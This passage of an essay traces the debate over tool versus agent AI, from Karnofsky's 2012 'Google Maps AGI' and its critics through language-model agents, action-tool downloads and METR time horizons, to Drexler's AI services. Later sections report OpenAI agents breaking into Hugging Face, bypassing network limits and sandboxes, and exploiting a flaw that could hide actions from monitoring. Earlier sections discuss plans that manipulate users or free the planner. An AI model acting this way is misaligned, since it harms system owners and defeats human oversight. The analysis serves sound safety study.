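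A LessWrong user reposted this part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps plans routes far better than he does. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he changes a setting and looks at another. Tricking him would serve no purpose, because the software isn't maximising anything that depends on his choice.

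He then defined tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well, while an agent executes action A. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the tool's second step, and Karnofsky thought the steps could be separated in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

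### The program, line by line

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the institute's work. They argued about it by telephone and then by email for six weeks (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). In one email, Karnofsky wrote his "Google Maps AGI" as a short program. If a health ministry asked it for the cheapest way to halve malaria deaths in one province, the program would run as follows.

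1. It turns the request into a utility function. Here an outcome gets a high score if deaths halve and the cost is low. Karnofsky assumed that this step needs only a human level of skill at understanding what a speaker wants.
2. It starts a loop that goes through all possible actions, one at a time. The list of actions is fixed. Let it contain bed nets, spraying and draining marshes.
3. For each action, a prediction function calculates what would happen. It uses a fixed set of data, larger than any person could process.
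4. The utility function scores the predicted outcome.
5. If the score is higher than any before it, the program stores the score and the action. With scores of 40 for nets, 65 for spraying and 55 for draining, spraying replaces nets and draining changes nothing.
6. After the loop, the program reports the stored action. The ministry can break the plan into parts and look at predictions for different dates and conditions, much as a driver looks at a route map.

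To make an agent, a programmer would change only the last line.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He imagined that researchers would work out how humans make predictions and run the same method on better hardware. He pointed out that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight, without rewriting their own code.

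Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn chose the prediction function. Tallinn later called it a rug that all the potential problems were swept under. He suggested that designers ask what their system would do with a really hard problem, such as whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science, and what would stop it from taking over more hardware to find the answer. Karnofsky replied that people can estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a formula can do the same.

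Karnofsky's reply seems right for a program with fixed data and fixed hardware. The worry about side effects applies to systems that can collect data or run experiments on their own. In the 2012 critique, he proposed that the tool recommend what data to collect and explain why. He also suggested that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a new tool.

### A loop around the predictor

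Tallinn's more damaging point was that someone could make an agent by attaching a second program to the predictor, even if the predictor itself still only answered questions. He described a "trivial" master program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. When Tallinn asked whether such an extension would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely."

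This problem affects any tool that predicts the results of actions well, even one that never proposes a plan, because the loop can search for a plan by querying the tool about one action after another. Whether the tool condition holds therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the program.

Karnofsky called the AGI he described enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he feared that the first reckless owner would use it to develop superweapons. But he thought research on friendly goals would not prevent this, since a greedy owner would ignore it. He wrote in 2012 that if people might rush to launch agents to gain power, the right response was security measures to stop them.

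Tallinn suspected that the Google Maps AGI was either a narrow AI or really an oracle. A narrow AI would be safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. An oracle would seem safe because the uses imagined for it were narrow. Karnofsky rejected both descriptions. He thought a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still be unable to improve on a method of prediction that evolution had taken millions of years to develop.

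The first description doesn't count against the proposal to keep AI subhuman, because it describes the kind of AI being proposed. But if Tallinn was right, much of the safety would come from limiting the system's ability, and calling it a tool would add less than Karnofsky hoped.

By the end of June, Tallinn and Karnofsky had reduced their disagreement to the probability of a future in which the first AGI is a tool of this kind, has no side effects, and is never used to build another type of AGI. Tallinn put it below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. He thought Karnofsky would put it above 99 per cent. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

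### Too many actions to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, answered the critique publicly in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He said that "Just make suggestions - don't do anything!" was an English sentence and not yet a design, and that the difficulties would appear once someone tried to write the program. He didn't say that a tool was impossible, or even that it was the wrong choice.

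One of them is the loop over all possible actions. Even a route planner doesn't check every route. It uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which roads to try first, and some of the faster methods guarantee only that the result is within a known factor of the best. The method then determines which of several nearly equal routes the driver sees.

Searching through general plans is much harder. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years. The program therefore has to generate a small number of promising plans and give the ministry the best of those. Even if the ministry states its goal perfectly, the answer will partly reflect which plans the search method finds easily.

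Yudkowsky also doubted that a faster copy of human prediction would be enough. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube takes at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can do this by thinking about the cube in the ordinary way, so the researchers had to study its structure and write software that works differently from a brain. To outdo them, a tool would need to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than scoring items on a fixed list.

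These difficulties apply to a tool that looks for plans. Karnofsky's first sketch, five days before the longer one, was a two-line program that takes an action suggested by the user and prints a prediction. It has no list of actions to search. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* describes a similar tool, which hears what the user intends to do and describes the major consequences, choosing its descriptions for their accuracy and not for their effect on the world. The post also questions whether every powerful tool must work by searching. With a tool that only predicts, the ministry has to think of the spraying campaign itself, though Licklider wanted people to supply the ideas anyway.

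### Answers that nobody can check

Yudkowsky wrote that if Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, tells a player to move a pawn or lose the game, the explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, if an AI gives doctors a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, they can't work out for themselves that the protein will fold into the shape the AI predicts.

A pure predictor can be as hard to follow as a planner, so this objection applies to tools of every kind. It is more serious when the answer is harder to test. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the cube. Biologists can make the protein and test it, although that takes time. A plan for ending a war is much harder to test, because the only full trial is to carry it out. One commenter on Karnofsky's critique imagined asking his program for peace on earth and getting the reply "press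 Enter for achieving peace". In his scenario, only crickets are left two years later.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that nearly the whole problem lay in how the AI summarised its plans. In *Tools versus agents* (2012) he considered an AI asked to prevent human suffering. Its list of plans might begin with dozens of ways to kill everyone. An honest list would be useful, because the user could reject those plans and correct the request. But a real plan would consist of instructions to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and email a certain politician. The user would have to rely on the AI's summary, and a badly designed summariser might describe "kill all humans" as "cure all humans". People could not solve this by picking the best of several summaries, because they would first have to know what the plan does.

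In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky tried to make his idea more exact by proposing that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, print its best policy in readable form instead of carrying it out. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has nothing readable to print, because it predicts by combining all possible programs, whose internal states could stand for anything, and its plans are just output signals.

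He added that when people ask about a plan's effects, they mean the effects they care about. If one of two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection, she would want to know. A system with no information that music matters to her might leave this out, and a system that listed every consequence would never finish.

Karnofsky replied that he couldn't understand Google Maps' calculations either, but he could get what he needed from the route map. He said software developers had solved this problem repeatedly. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for recommending films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he said it would be much harder to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of finding out, but neither man offered evidence about Netflix.

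A route map works because drivers already know what matters about a journey, such as how long it takes and which roads it uses, and they can see on the screen if the route goes to the wrong town. Nobody has an equally good display for a plan to reform an economy. Karnofsky's experience with ordinary software is therefore a better guide to tools for familiar tasks than to the general AI he had in mind.

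### Explanations chosen for their effect

Yudkowsky saw a problem with the obvious remedy of requiring a plan that the user understands. He warned that a program scored on what its user comes to believe will choose its words for their effect on that user, like the travel software that hid a cheaper route.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from another commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. It has predicted that he will then take his own life, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky noted that other scoring rules fail differently. If the program gets credit only for good outcomes, it may tell the patient something false because believing it leads to a good outcome. If it gets credit for making him happy, it may persuade him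 to take drugs.

Karnofsky's program, as he wrote it, doesn't have this fault, because it scores only actions and displays the highest-scoring one in a fixed format. The objection applies only to tools that also score their own reports by what the reader will believe or do. Yoshua Bengio's later design is meant to rule this out by training a predictor without regard to the effects of its answers.

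But developers could introduce such scoring without meaning to manipulate anyone. A participant in the reading group on tool AI imagined a future Google Maps that sends drivers along different roads to prevent traffic jams, and learns from where they go. It would then give each driver whatever recommendation best helps it manage everyone's traffic. Though it would still display an ordinary route on a map, it might learn to send people past places where they like to stop or, if it doesn't count failed journeys, along roads with more accidents.

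### Software that acts without asking

Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool because practically all software so far could run as one. Yudkowsky replied that most software doesn't make suggestions to anyone. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its own fuel mix. Factory robots do the work themselves instead of showing workers how to move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how much software gives advice because that is the software they see.

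In 2011 Karnofsky wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". A year later Yudkowsky observed that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" Google Maps.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, though most of his examples are systems with narrow jobs that engineers could test thoroughly. Karnofsky had also told Tallinn that people connect software to an acting agent only when they are very confident that it is safe, but that means a tool may become an agent once people trust it enough. These problems come from what people will choose to do with tools rather than from how tools are designed, so they count against the stopping condition, as does the economic pressure to use agents.

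### When the best plan is to free the planner

Armstrong returned to the subject in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). He considered a tool AI that has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. He argued that for almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal."

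In the malaria example, the program might give a score of 90 to a fourth plan, in which the ministry hands the program the budget and lets it redirect the spraying teams every day. That could be good advice. Armstrong added that the plan could be less explicit, such as a complicated scheme that produces an agent as a side effect, or one that makes the ministry consult the program constantly and always follow its advice.

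Despite the title, the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. A program that ranks plans by their results would put this one first for the same reason it puts a short route above a long one. A commenter objected that a tool stops by default when it finishes its task. Armstrong answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. Both are right, but nothing happens until the ministry accepts the plan, so the safeguard is a person who recognises what the plan would do.

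In his 2012 post, Armstrong gave a reason to doubt that safeguard. If a plan requires people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, they will become suspicious and stop. The plan will then fail, so a tool that predicts this will give it a low score. The plans with high scores will be those that people can't stop, or don't want to stop until it is too late. He concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

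This holds only if the program predicts how its own users will react to the plan. One member of the reading group suggested having it assume that users will carry out every step, whatever they think of it, so that being seductive wouldn't raise a plan's ranking. The same member warned users never to name a tool AI as the one who will carry out the plan. That deals with Armstrong's simplest case, but not with a plan that tells the ministry to hire a software company, which then builds the agent. Neither of Armstrong's arguments applies to a tool that only predicts the results of plans people bring to it, because it doesn't rank plans.

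### Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In 2014, Nick Bostrom compared tools with three other types of AI: oracles, genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an earlier discussion from the same reading group, summarises these three. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-term. For the traveller in Leeds, an oracle would say how to reach Lyon, a genie would book the trip and wait, and a sovereign might manage all the traveller's business for years.

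Bostrom thought that each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, an owner could ask an oracle for the blueprint of a genie. The types therefore differ less in what they could eventually do than in how people might control them. He also thought the safest type was less obvious than it seemed. An oracle that works exactly as intended still gives great power to whoever asks the questions. A human operator can't hijack a sovereign once it is running, according to *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the book. But a sovereign's designers would need to get it right on the first try.

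Bostrom's doubts about tools in *Superintelligence* (2014) start from the assumption that a powerful tool must contain a powerful search. According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of the book, the search may find a dangerous solution or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. A developer who expected only a tool might have taken no precautions against an agent. Bostrom therefore wrote that giving a system an explicit agent structure "can be a way of increasing predictability and transparency".

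A dangerous solution is a risk only when someone asks the tool to find solutions. Unplanned agent-like behaviour is a wider problem, because training is itself a search through possible programs. A later commenter in the reading group pointed out that this search may find an agent whose goals differ from those the developers were selecting for, even if they were trying to train a simple predictor. Bostrom prefers building agents deliberately, but the designers would still have to give them the right goals.

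### What Karnofsky gave up in 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was advocating work on the risks of advanced AI. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he explained that in 2012 he had taken experts' lack of interest in the institute's work as a sign that they had a strong argument against it. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at that argument.

The reaction to Bostrom's book changed Karnofsky's mind. He saw no AI researchers using an argument like his, which "lowered the likelihood (in my mind) that this distinction was important at all". This is fairly weak evidence about tools. He had also come to think that many researchers were uninterested in these risks without concrete reasons for dismissing them, and such people could easily have overlooked a good argument.

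His other reason was technical. In 2012 he had thought it unlikely that agents would be easier to build than tools, or that people would find it hard to see how an algorithm reaches its answer. He had since learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and about reinforcement learning. It now seemed to him that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. It also seemed extremely hard to see how systems built with either method work. This weakened the assumptions behind the Google Maps AGI that programmers could easily leave out the step that acts and could show users how the program reached its result.

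He wrote that the tool approach carried "a greater risk that this approach will prove infeasible" than he had believed, but he did not think it had "no potential". He did not say that a working tool would be as dangerous as an agent, and neither of his reasons implies it. But if agents are easier to build, developers who keep to tools will have to do harder engineering for a product that does less.

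## How language models went from answering questions to acting

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern predicted that agents would outcompete tools. They would be worth more money because they don't have to wait for people, and they would become more intelligent because a system that chooses its own data, calculations and experiments learns better than one that can't.

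Language models have since become the main test of that prediction. ChatGPT answered questions when OpenAI released it in 2022. Four years later, software built on similar models was writing code, using websites and sometimes entering computers without permission.

### People as the slowest step

The economic half of Gwern's argument is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take.

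Suppose a machine works on a task for nine minutes and a person then spends one minute approving the result. If engineers make the machine 100 times faster, its part takes 5.4 seconds, but the approval still takes 60, so the whole task takes 65.4 seconds, about nine times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast machine would make the task only ten times faster. With the machine that is 100 times faster and no approval, the task would take 5.4 seconds, about 111 times faster than before.

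If the machine's share of the time is p and the machine becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Here p is 0.9 and s is 100, which gives 9.2.

The machine now sits idle for 60 of every 65 seconds while someone reads its output. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer causes half the delay, speeding up the rest of the system can never make it more than twice as fast. He thinks firms will have more reason to remove the person as machines improve, even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

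Gwern also expects the person to become less useful. Drivers who follow satellite navigation lose the skill to correct it, and he sees a similar decline in chess teams of people and programs. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was leading the pilots it had to approve decisions without scrutinizing them.

The person could save time by approving only some of the results. If they check one in ten, approval takes an average of six seconds per result, and the process runs about 53 times faster than it did originally. This keeps most of the speed, but the other nine results take effect without anyone's approval, so the system is no longer acting as a tool for most of its work.

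A stronger reply is that speed often matters little. The traveller in Leeds loses nothing by taking a minute to approve a ticket for Thursday. Gwern's argument is strongest where delay costs money or there are thousands of decisions to make, as in trading. He answers that people want results anyway, and that Google Maps users want to be at their destination rather than to get good advice. He concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

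### Learning by choosing

Gwern considers the other half of his argument more important. A system that learns from a fixed set of data mostly gets more of what it already knows. If it has 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it needs more photographs of cats, and another thousand of dogs will hardly help.

Choosing what to test can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a new glue fails. If it tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand tests before two fall close enough on either side of the answer. If it starts at 500 and uses each result to halve the remaining range, it needs only ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results of the same form, in which the number of examples needed grows with log(1/ε) instead of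 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error.

A system can also choose how to compute, by spending more effort on the hard parts of a problem, and it can choose which experiments to run. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict human moves from records of games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that never appeared in the records. Choosing experiments is even more important for robots. A collection of random arm movements will probably contain no successful grip, so a system that only studies the collection can't learn what success looks like.

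Gwern adds that experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of such mistakes. A tool trained on those records may therefore fail badly as soon as it is used outside routine situations, even though it is not an agent.

However, Gwern counts every choice as an action, including the choice of which part of a photograph to process first. A tool AI, as defined here, takes no action in the world, so a route planner that calculates longer at a difficult junction is still a tool. AlphaGo played itself inside a computer, and the finished program could have shown its moves on a screen for a person to play. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore supports training tools with methods developed for agents. Such training has risks, since a system rewarded for winning may learn to aim at winning, but the finished product doesn't have to act in the world.

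The argument is stronger when the useful data are outside the machine, as in the glue laboratory. Karnofsky wanted the tool to recommend which data to collect. The laboratory's ten tests must happen one after another, so each would have to wait for a person to act on the recommendation, and by Amdahl's law those waits would again limit the overall speedup.

### What the agent's imitation of a tool proves

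Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent always matches or beats the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, which in effect makes it a tool. It can therefore match the tool whenever acting wouldn't help, and otherwise it can do better.

This is right as a statement about capability. An agent can do everything a tool can, so its best option is at least as good as the tool's. But its worst option is also at least as bad. A route planner with a bug prints a bad route, while software with the same bug and access to a credit card may buy the ticket 40 times. The proof is about the best possible agent and doesn't guarantee anything about the agents people actually train.

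It doesn't establish that agents make more money either. Gwern says this requires an agent to have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and to run long enough to earn back the cost of its exploration. An agent that learns by trial which refunds to grant will grant some wrong ones, and its owner has to pay for them. Gwern admits that agents are also harder to build and can need much more computation to train. A bank that only lets its agent write reports pays these extra costs but uses the agent as a tool. Whether agents make more money therefore depends on what developers can build and what their customers allow.

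### From predicting text to booking a train

A language model takes in a text and estimates which fragment is likely to come next. A program picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After training on enough writing, the model will usually continue a question with an answer. A person reads the answer and decides what to do, so at this stage the model is a tool.

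Gwern thought the danger of agents hidden inside tools was mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, yet it imitated agents well. Predicting text is not enough to carry out a task such as buying a train ticket, so developers made four additions that let models act.

1. Tool calls connect the text to other software. Developers include a list of available functions in the model's input, with the format for requesting each one. When the model writes a request for Thursday's trains from Leeds to Lyon, the scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the timetable to the text. The model has still only produced text. But if the function makes a payment instead of searching a timetable, the same kind of text buys a ticket.
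2. A loop removes the person from between the steps. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer text, and the model writes either another request or a statement that the job is finished. Tallinn's "trivial" master program of 2011 was a loop of this kind.
3. Memory lets the work outlast the text. A model can take in only a limited amount at once, so the scaffold saves notes in a file and loads them when they are needed. If a strike cancels the train on Wednesday, the notes still contain the hotel's address.
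4. Reinforcement learning on completed tasks improves the whole sequence. Suppose the model tries ten times to repair a faulty program, and three attempts pass an automatic test. Training then makes everything the model wrote in those three attempts more likely, including the decisions to look something up or to try again after an error. If one attempt passed by a trick, training reinforces the trick as well.

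A developer can undo the first three additions by changing ordinary software. The fourth changes the model itself, so some of the persistence that used to come from the loop now comes from the model. This partly answers the critics of Soares who asked which part of an AI system wants things.

Developers made the fourth addition openly. When OpenAI (2025) released its o3 and o4-mini models, it said it had trained them to reason about when and how to use tools. It called this a step toward "a more agentic ChatGPT" that could carry out tasks independently.

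Stein points out that how often a person must approve something depends on how developers and users configure the system. None of the four additions determines it. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri ask the user at most steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can take many steps after a single request, and it has a mode that skips requests for permission. The same software can therefore operate at the third or the fourth level of the Lyon example, depending on its settings.

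### What developers download for their agents

Many developers publish functions for agents in a common format, the Model Context Protocol, which appeared in November 2024. Small programs called servers use this format, and each gives an agent one or more functions, such as reading a calendar or sending an email. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, used these public servers to find out what agents can do.

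Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. After filtering, 19,388 remained, with 177,436 functions between them. A language model sorted the functions into perception, reasoning and action tools. To test the sorting, fourteen people labelled 100 functions each and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time. To estimate use, Stein added monthly download counts from two public software libraries.

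Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in these downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Action tools made up only 36 per cent of published tools, so developers were choosing them disproportionately often. Most of the growth came from software that lets an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

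The download figures are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. Each download counts as one installation, but an agent may then call the server's functions a thousand times or never. He also had to count each installation as one use of every function on the server. If a server has nine functions that read email and one that sends it, each download adds nine uses to the perception count and one to the action count, even if the agent only sends email.

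Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. About 90 per cent of the server downloads were for software development and other computing work, so the shift to action is well documented for programmers but much less so for hospitals or law firms. The counts also can't show whether an action tool waits for approval each time.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The nonprofit METR measures how difficult a task agents can complete on their own. It gives them tasks that people have also done and judges each task's difficulty by how long people took. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50 per cent completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

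On METR's original chart, time horizons doubled about every four months, or rose eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At a success rate of 80 per cent, the horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

By then the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May 2026, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

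The time a task takes people is not a consistent measure of how hard it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily. Advancing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Progress may have been quite uneven even where METR's chart shows a straight line.

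The November update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

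Results from inside companies are also lower than METR's tests would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

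In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used data of this kind to estimate how long a task agents can finish with 80 per cent success. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some of the failed tasks may have been unclear or impossible. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

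Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers. Someone who knows the particular field may be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. The 80 per cent figure matters more for human control than the 50 per cent figure. If one result in five is wrong and users can't tell which, careful users have to check all five, so the minute of approval is still needed.

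### Agents outside their authorised scope

Some agents have instead failed by continuing when they should have stopped. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with limited access to anything outside it. OpenAI reported that its earlier models would stop when they reached such a limit and return to the user. A newer model, built to work for long periods, often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

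In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other agents went beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents.

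Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also examined OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Like the cheating on programming tasks, these cases don't show that the agents had lasting goals, or that they sought power as instrumental convergence predicts. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for getting past obstacles such as a broken link or a missing file, and the agent may treat a security limit as another one. Entering someone's computer this way can still harm the owner, even if the agent has no lasting goals and isn't seeking power.

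The cases also suggest that agents can do harm even when their general ability is low. The models METR tested in November still had poor research judgement, but breaking into computers requires much less of it. Software can also often check whether an attempt has worked, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI withdraws tool use for eleven days

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, that the improvements were not enough.

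The second pause began with a search test on 20 September. An agent had to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, it bypassed the network limits and contacted an outside chatbot. An automatic cut-off didn't work, and staff stopped the test manually two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

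OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a model after training. A model that can't call functions only produces text, so the pause briefly turned OpenAI's most capable agents back into something close to tools. OpenAI could do this quickly, without retraining the models, because their ability to act depends on the scaffold.

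OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, after 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. It then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models, with internet access barred during training, and announced the resumption on 23 October.

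So a leading developer can withdraw agency when it wants to. But OpenAI then returned its best models to work as agents inside a stronger sandbox, rather than keeping them as tools. This is closer to the confinement Vinge distrusted than to Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. OpenAI even relied on agents to find the security holes. A company also gives up far less by going 11 days without tool use than by promising never to sell agents.

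### Agents below human level, with people still checking

Vinge expected machines to stop being tools once they were far more intelligent than people. But language models began to act when the evaluations they designed were still of no use to METR's staff. Keeping machines as tools therefore requires a separate limit on what they may do, because a limit on their general ability isn't enough. Developers could adopt the limit on actions themselves, or a law could impose it.

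Developers also made this change deliberately. They wrote the loops, published the functions, trained models to use them and advertised the result, though they did not plan the break-ins. Bostrom had worried about a different route, in which a tool develops agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. Karnofsky had thought in 2011 that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect Google Maps to a car, but developers were strongly tempted to do something similar with language models.

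People have handed control to AI systems, as Gwern expected, but more slowly than his argument suggests. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68 per cent restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. In high-stakes occupations, the functions he found mostly handle the less critical parts of the work, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

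Supervised agents may nevertheless be very productive. After an 11-week investigation of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

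Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. She works at METR but gave this as her personal view and had not seen the redacted evidence.

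People who check agents' work because agents make mistakes will check less as the mistakes become rarer, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But those who check because they want to make the decisions themselves may go on checking about as much as agents improve. OpenAI's researchers, who know both the agents and the incidents, were asked what they would give up for three more months with the best coding agents. Their median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff.

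## Drexler's proposal for many AI services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, the engineer who disagreed with Vinge about confining a superhuman machine, later argued that people could have superhuman abilities without building one machine that has them all. In a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he proposed getting these abilities from many separate AI services, each with a defined task, limited resources and a stopping point. He called the collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

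One of Drexler's examples is a translation service, which takes in a text, returns it in another language and then stops. It might translate better with more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, but it would use that knowledge only to choose words.

Drexler expects AI services to eventually match or surpass people at every task, so CAIS does not limit how capable AI can become. CAIS is still relevant to the proposal to keep AI as a tool, because it suggests that people could limit what each system works on instead of how capable it is.

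An agent can also be a service in Drexler's sense, if its task, time and resources are limited. He expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world, and he said in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that agents "are not central, they are products". For example, one travel agent AI might have £600 to get a customer from Leeds to Lyon and back, and stop when the customer is home. Another might have standing orders to reduce a company's travel costs, with no end date and no limit on the accounts it may open. Both are agents, but only the first is a service.

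### Designing a drug with services

Suppose a public laboratory wants a drug for a strain of tuberculosis that resists existing treatments. With one superhuman agent, it could state the goal, hand over the budget and wait. Drexler would instead divide the work, as large institutions do. Competing systems would propose and criticise plans, people would choose among them, specialised systems would carry out bounded jobs, and other systems would check the results. He describes this approach in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent summary of his ideas that Anthropic's model Claude drafted and he edited.

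The laboratory's staff first choose a protein that the bacterium needs to survive. Three design services each receive the protein's structure and ten hours of computing time, return 100 candidate molecules and stop. Prediction services estimate how well each of the 300 molecules would block the protein, whether it would harm the liver and what it would cost to make. Critic services then look for flaws that the predictions missed.

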